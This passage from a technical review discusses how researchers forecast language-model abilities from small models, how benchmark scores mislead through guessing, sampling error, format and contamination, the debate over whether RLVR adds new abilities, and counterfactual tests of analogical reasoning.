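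For each question, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely models' scores correlated with their training compute. On ARC Challenge, a science test, the correlation was above 0.75 on about 90% of questions when the score was the log probability of the correct answer. When they divided the correct answer's probability by the total for all the options, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high. The share was lower still for accuracy. Even the Brier score didn't restore the correlation, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

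These shifts may not cancel out over a whole test. A model gets a question right only if no single wrong option is more probable than the right one, and the average probability of the wrong options is a poor guide to that. A forecaster would need a separate trend for every wrong option on every question. The researchers found some sign that such trends exist, but the probabilities of wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has shown that they can be forecast well enough.

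Irregular scaling is also common. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a study by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models of many sizes on several collections of text. Lourie, Hu and Cho plotted each task's score against the models' loss on separate text and checked whether the points lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They did for only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, were too noisy, showed no trend, or rose suddenly in an S-shaped curve.

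The 39% figure comes from one set of models and tasks, and the paper gives no numerical cutoff for a close fit. Some of the failures may also be due to how the experiments were set up. CommonsenseQA changed direction in Gadre's results but followed a clean line in another team's, which used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the second team's results because the models' losses were too similar to reveal one.

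Poor tuning may be another cause. In their 2026 study of small models, Lourie and colleagues couldn't see the scaling law for the loss when they tried only 4 or 16 settings per model size, but they got an accurate one with 256. They argue that forecasts of task scores have the same kinds of problems, plus others of their own. So the 39% reflects how reliable these forecasts are in current practice, and better experiments might raise it.

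### Hinted scaling laws

The longest forecast of an ability that small models seem to lack comes from a Stanford team. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made the test easier by adjustable amounts, so that even weak models could get some questions right. The amount of help is the hint level, H, and H = 0 is the original test. They tried three kinds of hint:

- **Truncation.** The prompt includes the beginning of a correct worked solution. At H = 0.4, the model sees the first 40%.
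- **Masking.** The prompt includes the whole solution with some words hidden at random. At H = 0.4, 60% of the words are hidden.
- **Logit mixing.** Before a model chooses its next token, it computes a raw score, or logit, for each candidate. The researchers add H times the logits of a stronger "teacher" model, which has seen the solution, and sample the next token from the result.

For truncation and masking, the team removed the final answer, so that a model couldn't simply copy it.

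Accuracy rose smoothly as they gave more help, even for models that scored almost zero without it. More help also had much the same effect as more compute. The researchers could therefore describe all the scores, with and without hints, by a single formula:

accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(aC + bH + c))

C is again the logarithm of training compute. A and B are the highest and lowest accuracies the curve approaches, and F is a floor for models that are still close to zero. The ratio of a to b is the increase in hint level that has the same effect as training with ten times the compute. If b is four times a, that increase is 0.25.

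The small models score zero without hints, but their scores with hints cover the rising part of the curve. The researchers can therefore estimate how steep the curve is and how much extra compute would raise the score as much as a hint does. To forecast a large model's score on the original test, they enter its compute and set H to zero.

The main experiment used Delphi, an open family of models with 447 million to 25 billion parameters, on the first 256 test problems of GSM8K. Without hints, every model trained with less than 10²² FLOPs scored 2% or less. The largest model, trained with 10²³ FLOPs, scored 25.9%. The researchers forecast this score to within 3 percentage points by using logit mixing on models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, a thousandth of the largest model's compute. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models' unhinted scores gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding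 models trained with up to 10²² FLOPs reduced the error only to 12 points.

Du and colleagues had found a threshold on GSM8K in their own models, so this is strong evidence that an ability can have a threshold and still be predictable. It is weaker evidence about how sharply an ability appears, because the formula allows a flat stretch followed by a rise.

The result depended on averaging scores over repeated training runs, with three runs at every size except the largest. Over nine forecasts from different sets of small models, the mean error was 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 points when using one run per size. Much of what looks like an unpredictable ability may therefore be chance variation between runs.

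The researchers also tested truncation and masking on four families of finished models, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-3. They used AIME, a school mathematics competition, and part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard questions. The average of the forecasts from the two kinds of hint was more accurate than the ordinary curve in 17 of 19 comparisons, including those on Delphi. Across the families and tests, hinting cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

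However, the ordinary curve was sometimes a very weak baseline. Fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, it predicted nearly 100% on AIME for the 32-billion version, which scored 12%. The hinted forecast missed by only 3 points, but a guess of zero would have missed by 12. Part of the fall in the median is therefore due to how inaccurate an ordinary curve can be when it has almost no data to fit. The Delphi forecast is more impressive, because a guess of zero would have missed by 26 points.

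#### What makes a hint informative

Hints that make a test easier are useful only if they leave some work for the model, so that better models gain more from them. As a control, van Adrichem and colleagues considered a procedure that gives the model the correct answer with probability H, and they prove that it adds no information to the original scores. Two models that score zero on their own will both score 50% at H = 0.5, even if one is close to solving the problems and the other is far from it.

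Logit mixing can fail in the opposite way. On AIME, the smaller Qwen2.5 models did better than the larger ones at some hint levels. The smaller models' predictions were less confident, so the teacher's logits changed them more easily. Rescaling those logits mostly fixed this, but the team chose that correction after seeing the problem.

The team also tried to forecast the loss on the worked solutions and convert it into accuracy. With only small Delphi models, the forecasts missed by 16 to 24 points because the conversion again had to rely on near-zero scores.

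#### What the method needs and where it is untested

Truncation and masking need a correct worked solution to every problem. GSM8K comes with solutions, but for AIME and HLE the team had frontier models write them. The team kept only the HLE questions that these models solved correctly, so the forecasts cover problems that some existing model can solve. To forecast an ability that no model has yet, researchers would need solutions written by people.

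Logit mixing also requires access to both models' logits and, in the form the team used, a stronger teacher with the same tokenizer. This makes it hard to use at the frontier, where there may be no stronger model. Without logit mixing, the weakness of small models limits how far ahead one can forecast. Delphi models trained with less than 10²² FLOPs scored at most 12%, even when the prompt included the whole solution except the answer.

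The forecasts were of held-out results from models that already existed. Delphi was the only model family designed for scaling studies, and its largest model used about a third of GPT-3's training compute. The researchers haven't tested the method on long agentic tasks or on dangerous abilities. They suggest giving an agent a hint by replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish it.

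### Other signals from weak models

Another method needs less compute. It also uses worked solutions but doesn't require the model to solve anything. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ran models on expert solutions and recorded the models' predictions at each token. They measured, for example, whether the expert's next token was among the model's top five guesses, and how uncertain the model was. They gave more weight to rare or difficult tokens in various ways, which produced 80 measures, and combined these into a single score.

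They tested 18 models on six difficult benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. On tests they had not used to choose the combination, its ranking of the models had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking, compared with 0.36 for the loss on ordinary web text. When they forecast accuracy later in a training run, over an 18-fold increase in compute, the error was about half that of existing methods.

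This method takes far less compute than sampling many answers at every hint level, because a model needs only one pass through each solution. But it ranks models without forecasting their accuracy, and the combined score depends on already knowing how some models do on related tests. Nobody has compared the two approaches on the same models and tasks, so we can't tell from the thousandfold and 18-fold ranges which is better.

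A forecaster can also look for an early change inside the model. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) studied small networks in which an internal component forms before the ability that depends on it, and used the component's formation to forecast when the ability would appear in each run. The component alone gave false alarms in an artificial language where it was useful for another reason, forming in all ten runs in which Howe had blocked the ability. Requiring a combination of signals removed these false alarms. This approach works only if researchers already know which component the ability needs.

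### Single tasks and the overall trend

Like the total loss, an average over many tests is usually easier to forecast than any one of its parts. Gadre and colleagues found clearer trends when they combined dozens of tasks, even though Lourie, Hu and Cho counted most of the single tasks in their data as irregular.

The research group Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. That month, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best models without such reasoning had gained only 6 points a year.

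Extending the trend from before reasoning models would have underestimated later progress. An earlier Epoch AI newsletter post put progress at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The best model in April 2024 scored about 128, so extending the older trend by two years would have given a forecast of about 144. The record in April 2026 was 162.

The newer trend may have changed too. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, as Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. A straight line through the records in Epoch AI's data insight gives about 168 for that date, which puts the model about five months ahead of the trend. But the index is uncertain by about 3 points either way for recent top models, and one record isn't enough to tell whether progress has sped up again.

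This forecast also differs from the hinted one because its horizontal axis is the release date, so the trend includes new training methods and rising budgets as well as scale. Even a forecaster who had predicted 174 exactly wouldn't have known which tasks Claude Fable 5.2 could do that earlier models couldn't.

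## What a single benchmark score leaves open

Like an index of many tests, the score on a single test can hide what a model can do, because very different abilities can produce the same number. Suppose that two models both score 60% on a test of 100 questions. Model A can solve 60 of the questions and gets them right every time, but always fails the other 40. Model B has a 60% chance of getting any question right. One run can't distinguish them, but five tries at each question can:

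| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on one try | 60% | 60% |
| Questions solved at least once in five tries | 60% | 1 − 0.4⁵ = 99% |
| Questions solved on all five tries | 60% | 0.6⁵ = 8% |

A model's pass@k is the share of questions it solves at least once in k tries, and its pass^k is the share it solves on all k tries. Pass@k is the better guide when something can check the answers, as when a programmer runs a model's code through tests and throws away the failures, and pass^k is better when nobody checks them.

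To estimate pass@k for one question, researchers usually take n tries, with n larger than k, and count the c correct ones. They then calculate the share of all possible groups of k tries that include a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries out of n. With two successes in ten tries, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into 1 − (1 − p)⁵ would give only 67%, and this shortcut gives too low a figure on average.

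In many evaluations, the model always picks its most probable next token. Every run then gives the same answers, so repeating the benchmark cannot distinguish model B from model A.

### Guessing and sampling error

On a multiple-choice test, some right answers are luck. If a model knows the answer to a share K of the questions and guesses at random among m options on the rest, then

score = K + (1 − K)/m

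If a model scores 40% on questions with four options, the share of answers it can identify is K = (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 20%, and half of its right answers were lucky guesses. The formula assumes that the model guesses at random among all four options whenever it can't identify the answer. A model that can never identify the answer but can always rule out one wrong option would score 33%, and the formula would give K = 11% instead of zero.

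Guessing inflates a score more when a model gets several tries at each question and only one has to be right. A model that picks answers at random will, on average, get 76% of four-option questions right at least once in five tries, but only 0.1% of them right all five times.

A score also depends on which questions happen to be on the test. With n questions, the standard error of a score p is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 60% on 100 questions, that is 4.9 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%. Correcting for guessing widens the interval. A model that scores 40% on 100 four-choice questions may know anywhere from 7% to 33% of the answers.

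If two models score around 60% on separate sets of 100 questions, the gap between them must be about 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A smaller gap may be enough if both models answered the same questions, because researchers can compare their answers question by question. The leaderboard of Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) is stricter and counts one model as better than another only if its whole 95% confidence interval lies above the other's. On 100 questions, that would take a gap of about 19 points.

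Repeating the same questions removes only part of this error. Five tries per question would cut model B's standard error from 4.9 to 2.2 points, but model A would solve the same 60 questions each time. Only a test on new questions can show whether the benchmark happened to include unusually many that model A can solve.

### When the format hides an ability

A model can also fail a question for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Developmental psychologists see the same problem in work with children, and call these extra requirements task demands. For example, infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand.

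Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied the idea to 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One of their tests used analogy puzzles made of digits, such as:

593 892 197
847 143 542
122 527 ?

The answer is 823. The middle digit stays the same within a row, and the first and last digits come from the same sets of three in every row. In the harder version of the test, the model had to write the answer. In the other, the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to a fixed list of possible answers.

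Models did better with the list, and the advantage was largest for small models in every family except Pythia. Hu and Frank also tested word prediction and grammar in two ways, by asking the model a question and by reading its probabilities directly. The gap between the two methods was again larger in smaller models, though the grammar result was only just significant (p = 0.046). In a 7-billion-parameter model that they followed through training, progress also appeared earlier on the less demanding tests. So the size at which an ability seems to emerge depends partly on how researchers test for it.

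Guessing may explain some of the result for analogies. Hu and Frank compared raw accuracies on a log-odds scale, which stretches differences near zero. With eight options, for example, a model with no ability at analogies would score 12.5% by chance when choosing an answer and almost 0% when writing one. That gap is huge on a log-odds scale, while the gap for a strong model that scored 70% when choosing and 60% when writing would be small. The word-prediction result doesn't have this weakness, because it compares the probabilities of the correct word.

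Answer format can lower large models' scores too. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested 31 models on 1,485 questions from five benchmarks and found 115 questions on which small models beat large ones. Asking for brief answers to these questions raised the large models' accuracy by 26 points and lowered the small models' by 3. On the school maths problems among them, the large models then outscored the small ones.

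That is probably an overestimate. Hakim chose the 115 questions because large models had done badly on them, so any change of prompt would tend to bring some of their scores back up. Trying the brief prompt on all 1,485 questions would have been a fairer test. But regression to the mean should also have lowered the small models' scores a lot, and they hardly changed, so brevity probably did help.

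### When leaked questions inflate a score

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers appeared in a model's training text. A model that has memorised 20 of 100 questions and can solve half of the others will score 60%, although its true success rate is 50%. Repeating the test won't reveal this, because the model will answer the memorised questions correctly every time.

New questions are a better check. *System 2 thinking in OpenAI's o1-preview model* (2024) describes a mathematics exam published in May 2024, seven months after the reported end of the tested models' training data, so the models couldn't have seen it. But a new exam may be easier or harder than the old one. Scale AI keeps some questions of Humanity's Last Exam private, so that a model's score on them can be compared with its score on the public ones. Another check is to alter known questions while keeping their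 structure.

The wording of a model's answers is a less reliable guide to whether it has memorised them. Hakim took varied wording as evidence against memorisation, but a model that has memorised only the final answer can still explain it in many ways.

### Whether the test measures what its name says

Even without luck, format problems or leaks, a mathematics test may not measure mathematical ability. Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure (the construct). In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analyses many benchmark scores together to look for the abilities behind them.

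Psychologists usually infer abilities from test scores with a latent factor model, which finds a few hidden abilities that explain why people who do well on one test also do well on certain others. With language models, this method tends to pick up model size. Scores on arithmetic and history may rise together across models just because large models do better at both, much as shoe size goes with reading skill among schoolchildren because older children have bigger feet and read better.

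A rival method from computer science extracts a few dimensions from benchmark scores and uses them to predict scores on other tasks. Kearns objects that it ignores measurement error, so the "capabilities" it finds partly reflect the quirks of particular benchmarks. In Kearns's own statistical model, a language model's size influences its abilities, which influence its scores, and the scores can contain measurement error. On data from a public leaderboard of open models, Kearns's model fitted better than the factor models after adjusting for complexity, and it predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the rival method.

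Kearns suggests that combining many flawed mathematics tests should give a better estimate of mathematical ability, by the law of large numbers. This is a real improvement on a single test, but only if the tests have different flaws. If they all use multiple choice, or have all leaked, the average has the same flaw, so combining tests can't replace a close look at the questions.

### Easy questions, many times

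The benchmark *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) builds repetition into its score. It has 544 questions that most people would find easy, in families of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries.

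In a test of 18 models, the five best got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try. All five solved every family by the lenient standard, which requires success within four tries. By the strict standard, which requires consistent success across both repeats and variants, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The weakest model scored 80 points lower by the strict standard than by the lenient one.

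Four tries at each of four variants make 16 answers. If a model got each answer right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The best models got all 16 right much more often than that, so their errors must cluster in certain families. These models resemble model A on most of the test and model B on a small part of it.

The perfect lenient scores only weakly suggest that the best models had some ability on every family of questions, because a model that can't count the mugs may still guess the right number at least once in four tries. The strict scores don't estimate how often models fail at everyday tasks, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that had caused errors.

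Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. That share depends partly on how many questions include pictures, but the small benefit from reasoning suggests that models often misread the picture. A model that miscounts mugs in a picture may therefore still be able to count well. The final version of the benchmark doesn't test analogy, although it was on the researchers' original list of 23 skills.

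### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The difference between models A and B is also central to a dispute that began in 2025. Developers turn a base model, which has only had pre-training, into a reasoning model largely through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. Scores on a single attempt rise a lot. The model may have learned to solve new problems, or it may just be more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

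Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions using up to 1,024 tries per problem. One experiment trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Score on one try | Solved at least once in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
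| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) nearly tripled a model's score with one try per problem, but the trained model solved fewer problems when given 256 tries. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version trained with RLVR solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and sometimes makes it lose rare ones. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions did better than its base model at every number of tries.

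#### Lucky answers and sound reasoning

With so many tries, a model could reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would solve 64% of the problems at least once in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the base model had solved. On GSM8K, 24 of 25 such problems had at least one sound solution, as did five of six on AIME, not counting one unclear case. They found the same pattern in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is nearly impossible.

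Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked reasoning on a larger scale. They had another language model judge every solution, and counted a problem as solved only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By this standard, a 32-billion-parameter RLVR model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 for up to 1,024 tries. The 2025 result is more convincing because that exam came out after the base model's training data ended. There was little difference on two easier tests, and no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

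This shows that ordinary pass@k overstates base models' reasoning ability on AIME. It doesn't show that RLVR created the ability to reason soundly, since the base model also produced some sound solutions and might catch up with more attempts. The judge may also have been biased towards the style of a reasoning model because it was trained on such a model's solutions, although the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand.

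Wen and colleagues also prove that RLVR should make sound reasoning more common, as long as sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does. But they assume that some attempts succeed and others fail, so the proof applies only to problems the model can already sometimes solve. It therefore doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues' conclusion.

#### Problems that a model never solves

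A common form of RLVR, called GRPO, compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem (a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero). With a success rate of 0.5%, all the attempts fail in 96% of groups of eight.

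The starting success rate seems to matter a great deal. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) reports on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on physics problems in which a familiar formula stops applying. The model learned all 10 types of problem it had solved more than 10% of the time before training, but only 6 of the 32 types it had solved less than 0.5% of the time.

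Changing the training method can help models learn tasks they rarely or never solve. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a small model had about a 0.5% chance of producing the desired behaviour. Rewarding only complete success didn't help, but rewarding partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50%. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), Cai, Fang and colleagues gave models worked solutions to a few problems at or just beyond the limit of what they could solve, then trained them with GRPO. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. But the worked solutions came from a teacher, so the gain doesn't show what reinforcement learning can add by itself.

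Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the strongest reply to Yue and colleagues in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They point out that pass@256 shows only the net change. If a model can newly solve 10 problems but can no longer solve 20 others, its score falls even though it has learned something. They followed problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model had failed in all 256 attempts, and found that ordinary RLVR made some of them solvable early in training, while the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems.

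Some of the gains may be luck, since a base model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem will fail all 256 tries 60% of the time. But Chen and colleagues also had the model learn only from problems where all eight attempts had failed, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. A model trained with GRPO would learn nothing from such problems, but their method gives every wrong answer a negative reward, which makes those answers less probable and others more probable.

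They also found that most of the damage came late in training. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, the average score on two tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7% with one try, but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256 tries (pass@256). A modified method that mostly ignored problems the model could already solve avoided these losses. It raised pass@256 by 0.4 points or less on three tests and by 10 points on AIME 2025, or only three of its 30 problems.

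Yue and colleagues were therefore right about what ordinary RLVR mostly did in these models, but a falling pass@256 doesn't prove that a model learned nothing new or establish a limit for reinforcement learning in general. These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes longer training that expanded what a model could solve on some difficult tasks but not on others.

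#### When reliability becomes a new ability

The two sides may also be closer than they seem, because reliability at each step can decide whether a model finishes a long task, as in the earlier example with 20 steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) applies this argument to RLVR. On a 50-step problem, a base model that gets each step right 80% of the time would succeed about once in 70,000 tries, so it would almost certainly fail a test that allowed 256 tries. At 98% per step, it would succeed 36% of the time. Most people would then say that the model had gained an ability, even though it had learned no new step.

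This works only if the model can also combine the steps, and it's unclear whether reinforcement learning teaches that. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training and build expressions with structures they hadn't practised. In *Select and Improve* (2026), however, models learned to solve chains of three to five arithmetic problems only if they had first seen worked examples of two-problem chains. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the models could already solve each problem separately.

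## Changing the surface of a reasoning problem while keeping its structure

A model that has learned a rule and a model that has memorised common patterns often give the same answers to familiar questions. Researchers try to tell them apart by changing the surface of a problem, such as its letters, names or wording, while keeping the rule the same. A model that has learned the rule should still be able to apply it after these changes.

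*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) calls such altered problems counterfactual tasks. A model should do about as well on them as on the originals if its method is general, and worse if its method depends on the usual conditions. GPT-4 and three other models of the time scored above chance on most of the altered tasks but did worse than on the originals. The paper concludes that their ability rested at least partly on methods that didn't transfer.

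A drop in a model's score doesn't by itself prove that its reasoning is limited, because the change may make the problem harder for anyone. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) found that humans and models are both generally more accurate when a logical problem describes a realistic situation than when it is arbitrary or contradicts what they believe. Evaluators therefore need to compare the drop in a model's score with the drop in people's scores.

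### One analogy in two alphabets

Much of the argument has been about letter-string analogies, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed in 1985. The solver sees one string change and has to change another in the same way:

a b c d → a b c e; i j k l → ?

Most people answer i j k m, because the example replaced the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Now suppose that the puzzle comes with a shuffled alphabet. Its first half is x y l k w b f z t n j r q, and its second half is a h v g m u o p d i c s e. The solver then sees:

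b f z t → b f z n; p d i c → ?

The rule is the same as before. In this alphabet n follows t and s follows c, so the answer is p d i s. Other ways of choosing the last letter give other answers:

| Where the last letter comes from | Ordinary alphabet | Shuffled alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| The next letter in the alphabet provided | i j k m | p d i s |
| The next letter in the memorised alphabet | i j k m | p d i d |
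| The last letter of the example | i j k e | p d i n |

Only the shuffled puzzle can distinguish use of the rule from reliance on a memorised alphabet. In both puzzles, copying the example's last letter gives a different answer from the rule. The answer i j k e isn't exactly wrong, because "end with an e" fits the example, but that rule is less abstract and researchers score the answer as an error.

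### GPT-3 against students

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave letter-string puzzles to GPT-3 and to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3's odds of solving a puzzle were 1.76 times the students' odds. If the students had solved half of the puzzles, for example, GPT-3 would have solved 64%.

In some puzzles, the two strings differed on the surface, for example because one had its order reversed or each letter doubled. In one variant, the solver had to apply the rule from a b c → a b d to "cold cool warm", which becomes "cold cool hot". Such changes made the puzzles harder for both GPT-3 and the students, and the types of puzzle that were harder for one tended to be harder for the other (a correlation of 0.7).

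They also invented the digit matrices, which are grids of numbers with a missing cell, like the one under answer formats above. GPT-3 could hardly have memorised such a new task, yet it beat the average of 40 students, although the best student made no mistakes. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) repeated the comparison with Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, and found the same effects on the digit matrices.

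Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had an emergent ability to solve a broad range of analogies without training on them. Their digit matrices are good evidence against simple memorisation, but their letter strings are weaker evidence because nearly all of them used the ordinary alphabet.

### Weak results on other abstract tasks

Gendron, Witbrock and colleagues (2023) came to the opposite conclusion in *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners*. They tested GPT-4 and the same version of GPT-3 on tasks where the solver has to find a rule from a few examples:

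| Task | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, puzzles on coloured grids, written out as numbers | 10.5% | 11.9% |
| Finding the function that transforms a list | 40.4% | 51.4% |
| RAVEN, picture puzzles described in words, answer written | 34.3% | 41.0% |
| The same puzzles with eight options (chance is 12.5%) | 46.1% | 69.7% |

Whether these scores support the paper's title depends on what they are compared with. The models scored far above chance on RAVEN, and the paper compares models with one another but not with people. An ARC grid can also contain 900 numbers, so a model might fail to identify the shapes in it before any abstract reasoning begins. Still, the low scores show that success on digit matrices didn't extend to every kind of rule.

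Asking the models to write out their reasoning helped little. Asking for a program that computed the answer made GPT-3 and GPT-4 perform worse, even though nearly all the programs ran. Gendron and colleagues infer that the models had understood the instructions but failed to find the rule.

Gendron and colleagues also fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA2-7B on the RAVEN puzzles in words. It reached 97.7% on new puzzles of the same kind, up from 13.5%. It scored 69.4% when the same kind of puzzle was written in symbols, and 55.7% on puzzles in words that contained four shapes instead of one. A model fine-tuned on the symbols did slightly better on the version in words (96.5%) than on the version in symbols (93.8%). They describe the trained models as highly invariant to syntax, but the results support that only for transfer from symbols to words. Both models clearly lacked the ability to combine rules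 they had learned on single shapes. LLaMA2-7B is a small model from 2023, and its failure doesn't show what larger or later models can learn.

### GPT models and shuffled alphabets

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, gave GPT-3 the shuffled alphabet shown above and made some steps two letters long. Its accuracy fell below 10% on four of the six types of puzzle, while 121 students did about as well as on the originals. The original study's lead author had expected people to struggle as well. GPT-3 kept its usual accuracy only on removing a repeated letter and putting letters in order, neither of which requires a letter that isn't already in the string.

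Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested more alphabets in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024), moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters or replacing the letters with symbols. They made 420 puzzles for each number of moved letters and compared three GPT models with 136 people recruited online. Across all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People's accuracy stayed fairly constant as the alphabet changed, but the models' declined, most of all with symbols.

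People and the models also made different kinds of mistakes. About 39% of people's errors followed another rule that fitted the example, such as "end with an e". The share was 22% for GPT-4 and 6% for GPT-3, whose wrong answers more often fitted no rule the researchers could find.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) then extended the tests. When the puzzles included one further change, such as reversed order, people got only 36% right and GPT-3 got 33%. So people's accuracy holds up better than the models' mainly on the simplest puzzles.

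The digit matrices gave a more surprising result. In the original task the missing cell is always the last one. Lewis and Mitchell moved it to a random position in one version and replaced the digits with symbols in another:

| | Original | Missing cell anywhere | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Both models beat people on the original task but did far worse than people when the missing cell was moved from the last position. When that cell comes last, the answer is the next thing in the text, which is what a language model learns to predict. This may explain why moving the cell mattered, though nobody has shown that it does. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference, but the symbol version left out puzzles in which numbers go up or down, which Webb and colleagues had found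 especially hard for GPT-3.

Lewis and Mitchell also tested GPT-4 on 18 puzzles about which of two stories better matches a third in its pattern of causes and effects. GPT-4 got all 18 right when the matching story came first and 13 (72%) when it came second. People scored 78% in either order, so GPT-4 did better overall, even though the order of the stories is irrelevant and affected its score.

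### The counting explanation

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) disputed that the shuffled alphabets had exposed a lack of analogical reasoning. They argued that these puzzles also require a solver to find letters' positions in an unfamiliar list, and that language models were bad at counting. To separate the two skills, they tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without being told to use code, the model typically wrote a short program to look up each letter's position, then worked out the rule from the numbers.

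When it could run code, GPT-4 did about as well as the 196 people in the study. In the version published in 2025, the model got 21.7% right without code, and 22.5% when the researchers gave it the same tool but told it not to run code. The improvement therefore came from running code. Writing out its reasoning without code helped somewhat, but left it well below human level. GPT-4 also correctly stated how many places apart two letters were only 10.8% of the time, for gaps of up to two places in either direction.

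The average hides large differences between types of puzzle. According to the error counts in the 2024 version, GPT-4 with code got 35 of 40 successor and predecessor puzzles right. It failed all 20 puzzles in which it had to repair a sequence with one wrong letter, and 14 of the 20 in which it had to sort a sequence. Many of the wrong answers followed a cruder rule, which people often use too. In one sorting puzzle, x k l y w becomes x y l k w, which puts the letters in the order of the shuffled alphabet but also swaps the second and fourth letters. For h r q a j, sorting gives j r q a h, while swapping the second and fourth letters gives h a q r j.

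Lewis and Mitchell replied that one can see that s comes after c in a shuffled alphabet without knowing that c is the 24th letter. They had also checked that the models could do this. GPT-4 was right almost every time when asked for the next letter, and it was nearly as accurate when asked for the previous one.

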